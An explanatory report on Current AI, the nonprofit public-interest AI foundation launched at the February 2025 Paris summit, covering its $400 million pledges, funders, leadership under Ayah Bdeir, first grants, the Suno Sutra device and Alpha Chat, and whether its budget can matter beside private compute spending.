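# Current AI, the public-interest AI foundation launched at the 2025 Paris summit, and the dispute over its size and purpose

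## What Current AI is and what was pledged

Current AI is a nonprofit partnership of governments, foundations and technology companies that pays for artificial intelligence meant for public use and now also builds some of it. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, launched it in Paris on 11 February 2025 with about $400 million in pledges and a target of $2.5 billion over five years. Martin Tisné founded it, and Ayah Bdeir, a Lebanese engineer and entrepreneur, has run it since January 2026.

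Current AI launched at the AI Action Summit, which France and India co-chaired in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. *L'intelligence artificielle* (2025), by the French foreign ministry, reports that 28 heads of state and government attended. Sixty-four countries and international organisations endorsed the closing declaration. Public-interest AI was one of the summit's five themes, alongside international governance, trustworthy AI, innovation and culture, and the future of work.

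Public-interest AI means AI systems, data and tools built to serve public needs rather than mainly to earn a return, and usually open to anyone. Mozilla's survey *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives the example of a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that is building speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. The licence leaves the recordings with the communities that gave them.

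Makers of open-source AI publish the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), its code and sometimes its training data for others to use and change. In practice people use the label loosely. Many developers release only the weights, so anyone can download and run the model but nobody outside can see what went into it. Mozilla looked at sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none came with the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition, asks for.

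In the debate over Current AI, "compute" means the chips, data centres and electricity needed to train and run AI models, and a "frontier model" is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Mozilla noted that on 1 September 2026, the top four models on a widely used index were all closed and the next four were open.

*Open Source AI Gap Map* (Willison, 2026) quotes Current AI's description of itself as "a global partnership building a public option for AI". A public option is a free or publicly funded alternative that exists alongside private products. Current AI adopted this label after its launch. In its February 2025 launch announcement, it used only the term "public interest AI".

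### Who promised money and who lent a name

Current AI released two versions of its launch announcement. *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025), the version posted by the MacArthur Foundation, describes a $400 million investment and gives no target for later fundraising. In the newswire version, Current AI called the $400 million "initial" and said it aimed to raise a total of $2.5 billion over the next five years. The MacArthur Foundation gave the same two figures in its own statement. The $2.5 billion total includes the initial $400 million, which left $2.1 billion to raise.

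The version that MacArthur posted ends with a list of backers under four headings.

| Heading | Members |
|---|---|
| Core partners | French government, AI Collaborative, Ford Foundation, MacArthur Foundation, Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, Google, Salesforce |
| Country partners | Chile, Finland, France, Germany, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, Slovenia, Switzerland |
| Supporters | Hugging Face, Instacart, Norrsken Foundation, Pleias, Sakana AI |
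| Champions | Eleven technology executives and investors, among them Reid Hoffman of LinkedIn, Arthur Mensch of Mistral and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face |

The core partners are the funders. The least familiar is the AI Collaborative, which belongs to the Omidyar Network, the philanthropy of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar (Kahn, 2025, *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation*, Fortune). Google is an odd funder because it develops its own frontier models, while Current AI now presents itself as an alternative to private AI. Accounts from 2026 tend to attribute Google's contribution to DeepMind, its AI laboratory.

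There is little evidence of money from the country partners other than France. Current AI attributed part of the $400 million to "other leading governments", but it neither named them nor gave a sum for any of them. The partner governments did sign a charter, adopted on the day of the launch. Digital Policy Alert's *Paris Charter on Artificial Intelligence in the public interest was adopted* describes its principles on openness, accountability, privacy and access to good data. The signatories undertook to encourage public-interest AI and to work on it with civil society, academia and affected communities. These commitments do not require a government to pay into the Paris fund.

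The supporters' role is less clear. Kahn took the label to suggest that these companies had committed less money than the core partners, which is a reasonable guess, though Current AI did not state that they had committed any. Each of the five also has a founder or senior executive among the champions, who signed an open letter in favour of the partnership on Sunday 9 February, two days before the launch. (Kahn counted ten signatories, but Current AI's list and *11 tech bosses back launch of 'public interest' AI partnership* (2025), a news report from the following day, both give eleven.) The two groups therefore largely overlap, and their contribution on record is an endorsement.

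### Conflicting figures

The total is $400 million. The Ministère de l'Europe et des Affaires étrangères gave the figure as €400 million, but Current AI and the MacArthur Foundation both used dollars, and the ministry probably just changed the symbol. The difference is small. Euronews' *Here's what has been announced at the AI Action Summit* (2025) converted $400 million to €387 million, and at that rate €400 million would have been about $413 million.

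France's share matters more, but the evidence for it is weaker. In July 2026 The Next Web's *A $400M nonprofit backed by France and DeepMind* put it at €100 million. Current AI's launch announcement gives no figure for France or any other funder. If The Next Web is right, France pledged roughly $103 million at the launch exchange rate, about a quarter of the total. That leaves nearly $300 million from the three American foundations, the AI Collaborative, Google, Salesforce and whichever other governments contributed. How that amount was split among them is not public.

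The reported number of governments ranges from eight to ten. One version of Current AI's announcement says eight but ends with a list of nine, and the other says ten. Kahn counted eight besides France. Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit* says nine but names ten countries.

Counts of the governments behind Current AI differ mainly in whether they include India, Switzerland and the host, France. Ten governments adopted the Paris Charter, namely India and the nine country partners in the table. The summit declaration, in the copy published as Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit*, lists nine "founding members" of a public-interest AI platform that is evidently the same project, and that list includes India but not Switzerland. The figure of eight is most likely the nine country partners without France. Ten is therefore the right count of governments that endorsed the idea, but how many paid is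 unknown.

The word used for the $400 million matters more than any of this, because each word implies something different about how much money Current AI already has. Kahn called it an "initial endowment". Strictly, an endowment is capital that an institution already holds and invests to live on the returns. At a payout of 5 per cent a year, a $400 million endowment would give Current AI $20 million a year indefinitely. Neither version of the launch announcement uses the word "endowment", and Kahn may have meant only starting money.

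In 2025, Current AI itself used the word "investment", which normally means money that someone puts in and hopes to get back with a profit. Bdeir has since rejected that meaning. The Next Web quoted her as saying, "They're not investors, they're funders." The word also doesn't make clear whether any money had been paid by the day of the launch.

By 2026 the usual term was "commitments", which both The Next Web and Willison used. A commitment is a promise. The funder may pay it in yearly instalments, may attach conditions, and may not have paid any of it yet. "Commitments" is the most modest of the three words and best fits the evidence. The $400 million is therefore not necessarily money that Current AI already holds.

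If the figures are read as commitments, they show little growth. In July 2025 Current AI (2025) wrote on Bluesky that it had the backing of "over $400 million". A year later The Next Web reported that commitments "now top $400m". By then, nearly a third of the five-year period had passed, and the partnership had about 16 per cent of its target, almost all of it committed on the first day. The Next Web also wrote that the group aims to "mobilise" $2.5 billion, whereas the 2025 announcement used "raise". The change may be only the journalist's wording, but in development finance "mobilise" commonly includes money that other organisations spend alongside a fund, which would make the target easier to reach.

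Current AI paid out its first grants in June 2026. They totalled $3.2 million, less than 1 per cent of the commitments.

### From three areas of work to "fund, build, bridge"

At the launch, Current AI set itself three areas of work: data, openness and accountability.

Data meant wider access to valuable, locally relevant datasets in fields such as media, healthcare and education. Tisné put the most weight on this, telling Kahn that the bottleneck for public goods in AI was data, not computing power. Much of what a researcher would need to build a model for cancer, for example, is not on the internet. Governments often hold such data in forms that the public cannot easily access, and in other cases they could create datasets that private firms cannot, provided they did so securely and protected people's privacy. Macron described the project somewhat differently in his launch statement, promising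 partners access to "data, infrastructures and computing power" and speaking of developing AI ecosystems in France and Europe.

Openness meant common standards and open-source tools. Tisné thought the market could still move towards either a few firms with proprietary models or open models that many people could use. He also wanted to support small models for particular uses, arguing that they use less energy and are easier for developers to check for bias.

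Accountability covered transparency, public engagement and auditing, which means examining a model or dataset for faults. France's Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs later described the remit more concretely, with projects on multilingualism, protecting children from AI risks, safety tools, and the controlled sharing of education, health and science data.

During this period, Tisné was the founder of Current AI, the chief executive of the AI Collaborative, which was one of its funders, and the special envoy for public-interest AI at the summit for France, another funder. Someone with ties to each party is an obvious candidate to bring them together when a new fund starts, but the overlap meant that Current AI began with very little distance from its backers. Even the press contact on the newswire announcement was an address at the AI Collaborative.

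Current AI was slow to become a separate organisation. It announced an interim committee on 13 May 2025. At the start of July, during a national AI conference in Rabat, it reported a closer partnership with Morocco, one of the charter's signatories. On 16 July it advertised for its first chief executive. Bdeir took up the post in January 2026, eleven months after the launch.

Bdeir came from Mozilla, where she had led AI strategy. Before that she founded littleBits, which sold magnetic electronic blocks that children could assemble into their own devices. It reached tens of thousands of schools before its sale in 2019. She has worked on open-source hardware since the start of her career and tends to describe AI as the opposite of littleBits, a sealed box that a handful of companies hand down to everyone else.

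Her strategy for Current AI has three parts, which she calls "fund, build, bridge". She described them a few months into the job in a podcast interview, which Graham edited for MIT Solve, a programme for social entrepreneurs, under the title *Open Source Is Mischief*. "Fund" means giving grants to people who create public-interest technology. "Build" is Current AI's own work with developers, companies and governments to put together a public-interest AI "stack", which includes every layer of the technology from the hardware to the applications people use. "Bridge" means funding networks and communities to join scattered projects into a movement.

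Current AI's grantmaking continues the 2025 plan, but its building work goes well beyond it. At the launch, Current AI did write of "developing and supporting" large initiatives, but Tisné described it to Kahn as a foundation that would give grants for datasets, small models, open-source work and audits. Bdeir wants to create an alternative AI system, from hardware to applications, with roughly the same funding commitments.

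She has also said openly that the organisation is awkward to run. She told her interviewer that Current AI is "a tech company, and a philanthropy, and a government organization at once". She has no doubt that the work needs all three, and she finds that the speed of AI has helped so far because it forces governments to move faster.

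## The case for a small public fund, and what it has built

Current AI's supporters make four arguments for it: public-interest projects lack data more than compute, markets neglect people with little money to spend, small models are often the better tool, and a technology that affects everyone's life needs a public option. The first three would justify a modest grantmaker, but only the fourth would justify the complete alternative system that Bdeir wants to build.

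### Data or compute

Tisné's claim that data is the bottleneck is hard to reconcile with the recent history of AI. Language models have become more capable largely because companies have used more compute to train them, and nobody has produced a frontier model with a good dataset and only a few hundred chips. OpenAI researchers found in 2020 that a model's errors in predicting text fall along a fairly regular curve as compute grows.

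Data mattered in that history too. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind used the same amount of compute that had gone into an earlier model to train one a quarter of the size on more than four times as much text. The smaller model did better on nearly all their tests. DeepMind could collect that text easily, but Tisné was talking about fields where nobody can easily collect data.

AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is closer to what he had in mind. DeepMind trained it on about 170,000 protein structures that scientists had worked out over decades and placed in a public archive. The training took the equivalent of 100 to 200 graphics processors (GPUs) running for a few weeks. More GPUs could not have replaced the archive, although DeepMind also needed first-rate researchers to use it.

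Bhashini, the Indian government's language-technology programme, had to create training data because many Indian languages had too little digital material. Its staff travelled around the country with translators to do this, according to its chief executive, Amitabh Nag, who spoke at India's AI summit in February 2026 (transcript in Digital Watch's *Inclusive AI*, 2026). Bhashini also paid for a large collection of spontaneous speech, which AI4Bharat's *IndicVoices* (2025) describes. The programme now runs its models about 15 million times a day on 200 GPUs, a tiny system by the standards of a frontier laboratory. Nag did not say how much compute the training took, but he said the data was still deficient.

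The Gap Map, Current AI's index of open-source AI, may point to a wider shortage of datasets. Of the 421 products it covered in depth in July 2026, 266 were software tools, 85 were models and only 50 were datasets, according to Willison. This is weak evidence, since the count depends on what Current AI chose to include and one dataset can serve many models.

A more serious objection to Tisné is that money may not be enough to get governments to release their data. They keep health records closed for good reasons. Anne Bouverot, the French president's special envoy for the Paris summit, said at the same Indian session that patients want privacy but would also share their records to help others with the same illness. She proposed a trusted institution that would give researchers the data but refuse it to insurers. Setting one up takes legislation and public confidence as well as grants. Because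 its partners include governments, Current AI is better placed than an ordinary foundation to attempt this, but none of the first grants that The Next Web described was for opening government records.

Tisné is probably right about specialised projects in medicine, science and smaller languages. But his claim does not apply to general-purpose assistants, where compute still matters a lot, and Current AI has since launched one.

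### Languages with small markets

Companies have little reason to spend money on AI for a language whose speakers can't pay much for it. The Next Web reported that about half of the world's living languages are at risk of dying out, and English dominates the big models.

Bdeir's examples come from her own life. She told the Indian session that she, her mother and her sisters write to each other in English on WhatsApp, partly because correcting Arabic voice recognition took longer than typing. In the podcast interview that Graham edited, she described asking an image generator for a flyer for an iftar, the meal that ends each day without food or drink during Ramadan. The picture showed orange hummus, small, nearly empty plates and no water. She blamed training images that reflect Western ideas of the Arab world. Arabic has hundreds of millions of speakers, so a small market can't be the whole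 explanation, and her examples are better evidence that companies serve some large groups badly.

The argument also understates what companies do for neglected languages. At the summit where Current AI showed its Indian device, the private Indian firm Sarvam demonstrated an assistant that people could call from a basic phone and use in Indian languages, The Independent reported in *India enters AI race with ChatGPT rival*. Some of Sarvam's models are open, and Digital India, the government's technology programme, offers them on Bhashini's platform. Microsoft's *LINGUA Open Call* supports open datasets and other resources for 16 European languages and dialects, including Basque, Maltese and Romani.

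The order in which companies add languages still fits the supporters' argument. Sarvam offers offline speech recognition for the ten most popular Indian languages, while Bhashini covers 22 and has begun work on Bhili, a tribal language without a script of its own. Microsoft's project gives money to universities and nonprofits, so it is closer to philanthropy than to commercial investment.

Bdeir answered the objection by raising consent. She said companies build multilingual models "to expand their market, regardless of consent or context", and that for some Indigenous languages the training data is a missionary translation of the Bible, used to train models before the community had agreed to anything. This is a better argument than the one about coverage, because it would still hold if companies' models covered every language. It also sets a higher standard for Current AI, which has to show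 that communities control what it pays for.

### Small models

Tisné's case for small, specialised models has a technical basis. A model with fewer weights does fewer calculations for each answer, so it uses less electricity and can run on cheaper hardware. A model with a narrow purpose is also easier to test. The developers of a model that only identifies crop diseases can test it on most of what farmers will ask, which nobody can do for a general chatbot. Tisné meant this when he told Kahn that such models are easier to deploy safely, though he was thinking of bias, not the deliberate misuse that worries critics of open models.

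People ask narrow-purpose models questions outside that purpose, and small models contain less of the knowledge needed to answer them. Cheap general models are also easy to find. A report by Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, found that open models trail the best closed ones by two to five months and cost a tenth as much, according to AIAIAI.FYI's news feed *Open source*. Text from the open model GLM-5.2 costs $4.40 per million tokens (fragments of words), compared with $50 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

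A public fund adds most where a small model needs data that no company will collect, which returns to Tisné's first argument. Low cost alone does not justify public money for small models, since Sarvam already promotes that advantage to its customers. Once a model runs on the user's own device, there is no further charge for each question.

### A public option, and independence from American firms

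Bdeir told TechCrunch that if AI is going to change every part of everyone's life, "there has to be a public alternative", free to anyone like the World Wide Web. In the podcast interview she gave three reasons why it should be open. Openness lets people outside the big technology companies help shape it. The field grew out of decades of open work, which companies should not now close off. And AI makes mistakes, including in policing, immigration and war, that outsiders can't investigate in a closed system.

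She doesn't expect those reasons to persuade governments by themselves. "You have to sell the medicine with the sugar," she said, and at present the sugar is independence. Many governments worry that a political decision in Washington could affect the American companies they rely on. In June 2026, for example, users overseas lost access to a flagship model and later regained it. The newsletter AI Actually (2026) called the episode AI's "most dramatic swing". SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI offers feds a stake, Anthropic gets out of AI model jail* (2026) evidently covered the same episode, reporting that the Trump administration had lifted its controls on Anthropic's models.

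One objection to the fund is that companies already give capable models away, and The Next Web doubted that a nonprofit could out-build them. Supporters can answer that companies could stop releasing free models at any time, and that hardly any of these models come with a proper account of their training data.

Current AI's projects also depend on American firms. Its Indian device runs on an Nvidia processor, Bhashini has hosted more than 300 language models on Microsoft's Azure cloud, and Google is a core partner of Current AI. Abhishek Singh, the Indian official who organised the February summit, has sensibly argued that no country controls every layer from energy and chips to applications, so sovereignty in practice means having a choice of suppliers. By that standard, an open model is useful even on an American chip, because its owner can move it to another chip.

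Governments could also act alone. South Korea has invited bids for a free, unlimited chatbot for all its citizens, built on at least 50 per cent domestic models, according to the newsletter This Week in NLP. Few of Current AI's partner countries could afford that on their own. Tisné argues for pooling the effort because countries other than the United States and China are "more in the same boat" than they think. The argument is therefore stronger for Kenya or Slovenia than for France, which supplied much of the money.

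### The first grants

Current AI made its first four grants in June 2026, averaging $800,000 each, to Masakhane, the Institute for Worldmaking, Portal sem Porteiras and the African Internet Rights Alliance. The Next Web described the work without matching it to the recipients, but most of the matches can be inferred from their names. Masakhane, a network of researchers on African languages, is almost certainly producing the datasets for more than 50 of those languages. Portal sem Porteiras, a Brazilian group that helps communities run their own networks, seems to match the project for offline tools that keep Indigenous data inside its Amazon territory. The African Internet Rights Alliance is probably developing the tools for auditing AI systems. By elimination, the Institute for Worldmaking is probably the Lebanese recipient, whose project The Next Web did not describe.

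The African datasets are a direct test of the first two arguments, since they supply missing data in languages whose speakers have little buying power. Their success will depend on whether developers use the data and speakers get better tools from it, and six months is too short to tell.

The Amazon project complicates the idea of a public good, because the result is only partly open if a community keeps its data inside its own territory and outsiders can't download it. Tisné has suggested combining open software with tighter control over data, citing the Māori view that information about their culture belongs to that culture. Bdeir admits that no grantee has fully settled who owns the data, The Next Web reported, but she considers trying to settle this part of the purpose.

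When asked in July whether $3.2 million could make a difference, she replied, "Scale is not always the measure. That is the Big Tech paradigm." But in February she had told the Indian session that the dominant companies work at such a scale of money and ambition that unless Current AI matches it, "we don't really have a chance to be a real alternative". Current AI is trying to provide both a grant for Amazonian communities, which suits her July answer, and a public option for everybody, which suits her February one.

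### Suno Sutra, from recordings to a spoken answer

Suno Sutra, Current AI's first joint build, is a handheld device that answers spoken questions in Indian languages without an internet connection. Bhashini supplied the language models, and a Current AI team under the engineer Andrew Tergis built the hardware platform. Bdeir said the work took five or six weeks.

It begins with Bhashini's fieldwork, which collected translators' texts and recorded speech as examples of each language. Bhashini used such material to train separate models to recognise speech, translate it and read text aloud. The models were too large for a handheld device, so Bhashini's engineers quantised them, storing each weight with fewer digits. Quantising usually reduces accuracy. Shalindra Pal Singh, who led this work, said his team had avoided any loss, but he gave no measurements.

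Tergis's team put the models on an Nvidia Jetson, a small computer for running AI away from a data centre, and wrote a first application for people with impaired vision. The user presses a button and asks about whatever is in front of the device, which takes a photograph. One model transcribes the Hindi speech and another translates the text into English. A language model then uses the photograph to answer the question in English. The translation model translates the answer into Hindi, and a speech model reads it aloud. In the demonstration, Tergis asked in English what was on the table, and the device correctly named the wrappers of three brands of chocolate bar. The presenters also asked it questions in Hindi.

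Errors accumulate along a chain like this. If each of the five steps were right 95 per cent of the time, and errors at each step were independent, the whole chain would be right about 77 per cent of the time. A buyer would therefore learn much more from error rates for each language, which the demonstration did not include, than from the claim that the device handles 22 languages.

The step through English has another drawback. Abhishek Singh described a scene from a film in which a young woman from a tribal community in Jharkhand labels pictures of insects for an American company. She marks one worm as harmless because she has seen in the forest near her home that it eats only dying leaves, but her manager overrules her. If the language model behind Suno Sutra had been trained on such labels, a farmer who asked about that worm would get the manager's answer in fluent Hindi. Translation makes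 a model's information available to more people, but someone still has to collect the local knowledge it lacks.

Suno Sutra is best understood as a prototype. A press release in The Tribune calls it a "reference device", a working design for others to adapt, and announces VYOMA, a challenge for developers to build on it. At the February session, Bhashini committed $110,000 to a developer challenge. Bdeir's list of possible improvements included lower cost, longer battery life and smaller size. The 15 million daily uses that Nag mentioned are for Bhashini's online platform, so they do not show how many people use the device.

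### Alpha Chat and the Sakana AI agreement

Alpha Chat is an experimental open-source chatbot that Current AI launched in Geneva in July 2026. Ten organisations, including Hugging Face, Mozilla and the MIT Media Lab, built it in seven weeks, each contributing a part such as safety tools or computing power. It was the first product of AI Potluck, a 12-month effort to make an easy-to-use AI product entirely from open components.

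The most important part, the Apertus model, came from Switzerland. EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot* explains that Alpha Chat runs on Apertus, which two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre developed and published in full, including the training data. Current AI chose it after an independent evaluation of open models for the origin of their data, openness, governance and ability in many languages, a list that does not include general capability. Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus* calls the model competitive with the best open models of the same size, up to 70 billion weights, and says its training covered more than 1,000 languages. That is a respectable claim for a public project, but it does not extend to frontier models.

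The chatbot's design is probably more distinctive than its answers. It displays the time and energy a user has used, lets the user delete all data with one click, and can show which tools it is using during a conversation. It also doesn't present itself as a person or try to keep people talking. A company that earns money from attention or data has little reason to offer all of this, so the design is a fair example of what a public option could do differently.

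Public AI, a separate nonprofit, has offered Apertus to the public since September 2025, before Current AI did. Alpha Chat adds the design around the model and some evidence that ten organisations can assemble a product quickly. Neither EPFL nor The Next Web gave test results or user numbers for the first version. AI Potluck's *Make AI Yours* has since introduced version 0.2 under the slogan "Your language. Your data. Your rules."

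The agreement with Sakana AI, a Japanese company, is at an earlier stage. The Next Web reported that the two will build a shared set of open components for Japanese and for communities in the Global South, but did not say what each will supply. Sakana AI is known for combining existing open models instead of training large new ones, which suits Current AI because it has little compute.

The project is harder to reconcile with the argument about neglected markets. Japan is a rich country where AI companies compete for customers. Bloomberg's *Google Invests in Sakana AI to Boost Gemini’s Presence in Japan* (2026) reported that Google invested in Sakana AI in January 2026 partly to promote its Gemini chatbot there. Sakana was by then worth about $2.6 billion. The Japanese half of the project therefore has to be justified by the case for independence, and a partner that helps to sell Gemini is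 an awkward choice for that. The half for the Global South fits Current AI's purpose much better.

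## Whether $400 million can matter beside private spending on compute

The $400 million pledged to Current AI is large for a charitable project but tiny by the AI industry's standards. Three weeks before the Paris launch, OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in American data centres over four years. The pledges to Current AI equal 0.08 per cent of that. In the week of the launch, France announced €109 billion of private investment in AI over the coming years, mainly for data centres and computing, according to *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), a report by the Cour des comptes, the national audit court. At the exchange rate of the time, the pledges to Current AI were worth about 0.36 per cent of that.

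The gap looks even wider beside the yearly budgets of the big technology companies. Fortune reported in October that for 2026 Amazon plans capital spending of about $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. At those upper figures, the four will spend $740 billion in a year. They would spend the equivalent of Current AI's $400 million in less than five hours, and of the $2.5 billion it hopes to raise in about thirty.

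Part of this contrast comes from what the figures count. The Stargate and French totals are announced plans covering several years, and companies can scale them back. Capital budgets are closer to real spending, but Amazon's includes warehouses, and all four companies also build data centres for ordinary cloud customers. The companies also expect to earn the money back.

Grants also pay for different things than spending on data centres does. A GPU can do a limited amount of work in an hour, and it loses most of its value within a few years. Once a community has recorded its language and agreed to share the recordings, any number of developers can use them at once, and the recordings will still be useful in twenty years. Comparing the two budgets is therefore a poor way to judge the value of the grants.

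The ratio does matter where Current AI has to compete with the companies for the same people and chips. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in June 2025 that Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, a quarter of what funders have promised Current AI. The ratio also matters for Bdeir's argument in February 2026 that a real alternative would need money on the same scale as the dominant companies, because even $2.5 billion would fall far short of that.

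### What the money could buy

Pricing the things Current AI might pay for is a more useful test. The estimates below for training models assume that a developer rents GPUs at $3 an hour each. They exclude salaries and failed experiments, which can easily double the cost.

Datasets are the cheapest to fund. African Next Voices, a project that reported its results in 2025, recorded about 9,000 hours of speech in 18 African languages with a $2.2 million grant from the Gates Foundation, or roughly $120,000 a language. At that price, $400 million would pay for recordings in more than 3,000 languages, and about $860 million would cover the world's roughly 7,000 languages. The real cost would be higher, because many languages have few speakers and no trained transcribers, but $400 million is still the right order of magnitude.

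There is demand for this money. The Masakhane African Languages Hub received more than 800 applications for one round of LINGUA Africa, a programme it runs with the Gates Foundation, Microsoft and Google's charitable arm. It chose 26, according to Brittle Paper's *Masakhane Names 26 Grantees for LINGUA Africa* (2026). One of them, Arusha Technical College, is building Tanzania's first substantial dataset for Tanzanian Sign Language. Another, HausaNLP, is working on models that can tell the dialects of Hausa apart. Many of the rejected applications were no doubt weak, but since only about 3 per cent succeeded, another funder should have little trouble finding good ones.

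Some datasets are expensive to create. The American organisation that helps to run the archive behind AlphaFold estimates that working out a protein structure again would cost about $100,000. At that rate, the 170,000 structures that DeepMind used would cost about $17 billion, more than forty times what Current AI has been promised. In medicine and science, the fund could therefore help to open or organise data that others have paid for, but it could rarely afford to create such data from scratch.

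Current AI could also easily afford to train small models. In 2025, Hugging Face trained SmolLM3, a general language model with 3 billion weights, on 384 GPUs in 24 days. That is about 221,000 GPU-hours, or $660,000 at the assumed price. A team that wants a model for one purpose would usually adapt an existing open model, which can cost a few thousand dollars or less in compute. The team would spend most of its budget on data and testing.

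A national open model such as Apertus costs much more. Its developers estimated that training the largest version would take 4,096 GPUs about 90 days, which works out at 8.8 million GPU-hours and $27 million. The Swiss universities had a public supercomputer, so they didn't have to rent those GPUs. The estimate is plausible, since OpenEuroLLM, a European project to build open models in the EU's languages, has a budget of €37 million. Current AI could pay for several such models, but each would take a noticeable share of its money.

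However, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the final training of V3, an open model that came close to the best closed models in late 2024, took only 2.8 million GPU-hours and would have cost $5.6 million at $2 an hour. Apertus needed about three times as many hours and is further from the frontier. But DeepSeek's figure excluded earlier research, and the company already had thousands of chips. It also had an exceptional team, which is harder for a fund to get than GPU-hours.

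$400 million is not enough to train a frontier model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, cost about $490 million to train. Epoch had earlier found that the training cost of the most expensive models multiplied by about 2.4 each year. If that rate has continued, training a frontier model at the end of 2026 would cost around $1.8 billion. The full $2.5 billion would cover one such training run but not the research before it, which usually costs more. Epoch estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and training in 2024, most of it on experiments and models it did not release.

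| Level | Example | Estimated cost | What $400 million would cover | What $2.5 billion would cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | African Next Voices, 18 languages | $2.2 million | About 180 | About 1,100 |
| Small model | SmolLM3 | $0.7 million in compute | About 600 | About 3,800 |
| National open model | Apertus | $27 million in compute | About 15 | About 90 |
| Frontier model | Grok 4, at its 2025 cost | $490 million | None | Five |
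| Frontier model | Late 2026, if the trend held | $1.8 billion | None | One |

A public chatbot would also cost money to run after it was trained. Epoch estimated that OpenAI spent about $2 billion running its models in 2024, when ChatGPT averaged perhaps 200 million weekly users, which is very roughly $10 per user for the year. If Current AI spread $400 million over five years and spent all of it on serving a chatbot at that price, it could serve about 8 million people. With $2.5 billion over the same period, it could serve about 50 million. Prices per answer have fallen since 2024, though people now give chatbots longer tasks.

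The fund therefore cannot afford to run a free chatbot for the whole world, whichever model it uses. Devices such as Suno Sutra avoid the problem because their owners pay for the hardware and electricity. Open models that governments or companies run for their own users also avoid it.

On these figures, the objection that the fund is too small applies to only part of the project. The money is enough to expand the data available for hundreds of neglected languages and to pay for small models that use it, but not to compete at the frontier. Training another general model would be a poor use of the money, since other developers already publish capable open ones.

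### Other funds

Current AI is about the same size as Humanity AI, a $500 million, five-year initiative launched in October 2025, according to Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that received one of its grants. The Ford and MacArthur foundations back both. Humanity AI concentrates on the United States, and more on civil society than on building technology. In September 2026 it invited American nonprofits to apply for $10 million in grants for community-led projects in education, work and culture, including projects that challenge AI (Humanity AI, 2026).

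Many funds in this field are far smaller than Current AI, but influence does not always need much money. The European AI & Society Fund's *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI* describes a pool that pays organisations to defend legal protections and investigate AI systems. The fund credits its grantees with winning a right to see what is behind the AI systems that run public services, which funding more datasets would not have achieved.

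Governments spend on compute at a much larger scale than Current AI. Through its InvestAI plan, announced in February 2025, the European Commission hopes to mobilise €200 billion, including a €20 billion fund for AI gigafactories, which are very large data centres for training models. The fund is about fifty times the size of Current AI's pledges. In November 2025, the Cour des comptes cautioned that the EU's AI plans still depended on its next long-term budget.

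If Europe does build the gigafactories, they could do more to help Current AI than to overshadow it. Apertus exists because Switzerland had already bought the computer it was trained on. A fund that can afford data, engineers and testing but not chips would do best to find a government willing to lend it chips, and Current AI's partners include governments.

### Promised money and spent money

All these comparisons depend on Current AI having $400 million to spend. Its first grants, made in June 2026, totalled $3.2 million, or 0.8 per cent of that. At an even rate of spending, it would have used about $147 million by early December 2026, 22 months into the five-year period.

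Current AI has spent more than the $3.2 million in grants, because it also pays staff and helped to build Suno Sutra and Alpha Chat. It does not appear to have published accounts or a schedule of payments from its funders, and no later grants are on the public record, so outsiders can't tell how much more it has spent.

Some of the promised money may never pass through Current AI. The MacArthur Foundation's strategy document, *Technology in the Public Interest*, says that the foundation's own grantmaking "contributes to" its commitment to Humanity AI and Current AI. This suggests that MacArthur can meet part of its commitment by funding other organisations directly. If so, Current AI's grants understate the spending that the partnership has prompted, while the $400 million overstates how much Bdeir can decide to spend. Adding up the headline totals of several funds might also count some grants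 twice.

Other funders have moved faster. Humanity AI announced its first grants, totalling more than $18 million, in May 2026, seven months after its launch (Ford Foundation, *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*). OpenAI's philanthropic arm launched a $50 million fund in September 2025 and had awarded $40.5 million to 208 American organisations by December (OpenAI Foundation, *Update on the People-First AI Fund*). It then committed another $50 million to 163 nonprofits (OpenAI Foundation, *Supporting Communities*, 2026).

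The OpenAI fund had an easier job because it gave unrestricted grants, averaging under $200,000 in the first round, to community organisations in one country. Current AI works across several countries and has to settle who will own the data that a project collects. It also had no chief executive for most of 2025. It made its first grants about five months after Bdeir arrived in January 2026, which is a normal pace for a new foundation. The earlier delay is harder to excuse, given that a head of state appeared on stage at the launch.

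France's record gives some reason to expect further delay. The Cour des comptes examined the second phase of the national AI strategy, from 2023 to 2025. The state had planned to spend €1.1 billion, a third less than it first announced, and had paid out only 35 per cent of it by 30 June 2025. It first committed funds to the largest scheme, a set of nine university research centres called IA Clusters, three years after announcing it. By mid-2025 the state had committed the scheme's full €360 million budget and paid out €61 million.

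The auditors attributed these delays partly to careful assessment of the projects and partly to how the government makes decisions. Investments above €15 million needed the prime minister's approval, which took several months, and officials also waited for annual events such as the Vivatech trade fair so that politicians could confirm the funding there. Budgets shrank in the meantime, and the IA Clusters lost 20 per cent of their money and two years of their planned duration.

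The report mentions Current AI only once, as a new international foundation created at the Paris summit, and gives no sum for it, so the findings about late payment concern other programmes. France might pay an international body in a single transfer, without the usual calls for projects and juries. But if the €100 million that The Next Web attributes to France followed the same pattern as the national strategy, it would shrink to about €67 million, and Current AI would have received perhaps €23 million of that after two and a half years.

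Delay harms some projects more than others. A fund that waits a year to train a model will probably get a better one for the same money. The French auditors give an example of how committing early can go wrong. The state designed a €73 million research programme in late 2021, after wide consultation, and did not make generative AI a priority because hardly anyone saw it coming. But a fund that waits to record a language whose last fluent speakers are old may lose the chance. That is a good reason for Current AI to pay for data first and fund models later.

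### Independence from its funders

Google and Salesforce sell AI products and are core partners of Current AI, which raises the question of whether an organisation can build an alternative to the technology industry with the industry's money. The AI Now Institute in New York and AlgorithmWatch in Germany and Switzerland, which both watch the industry closely, criticised corporate influence at the Paris summit but did not make that criticism of Current AI.

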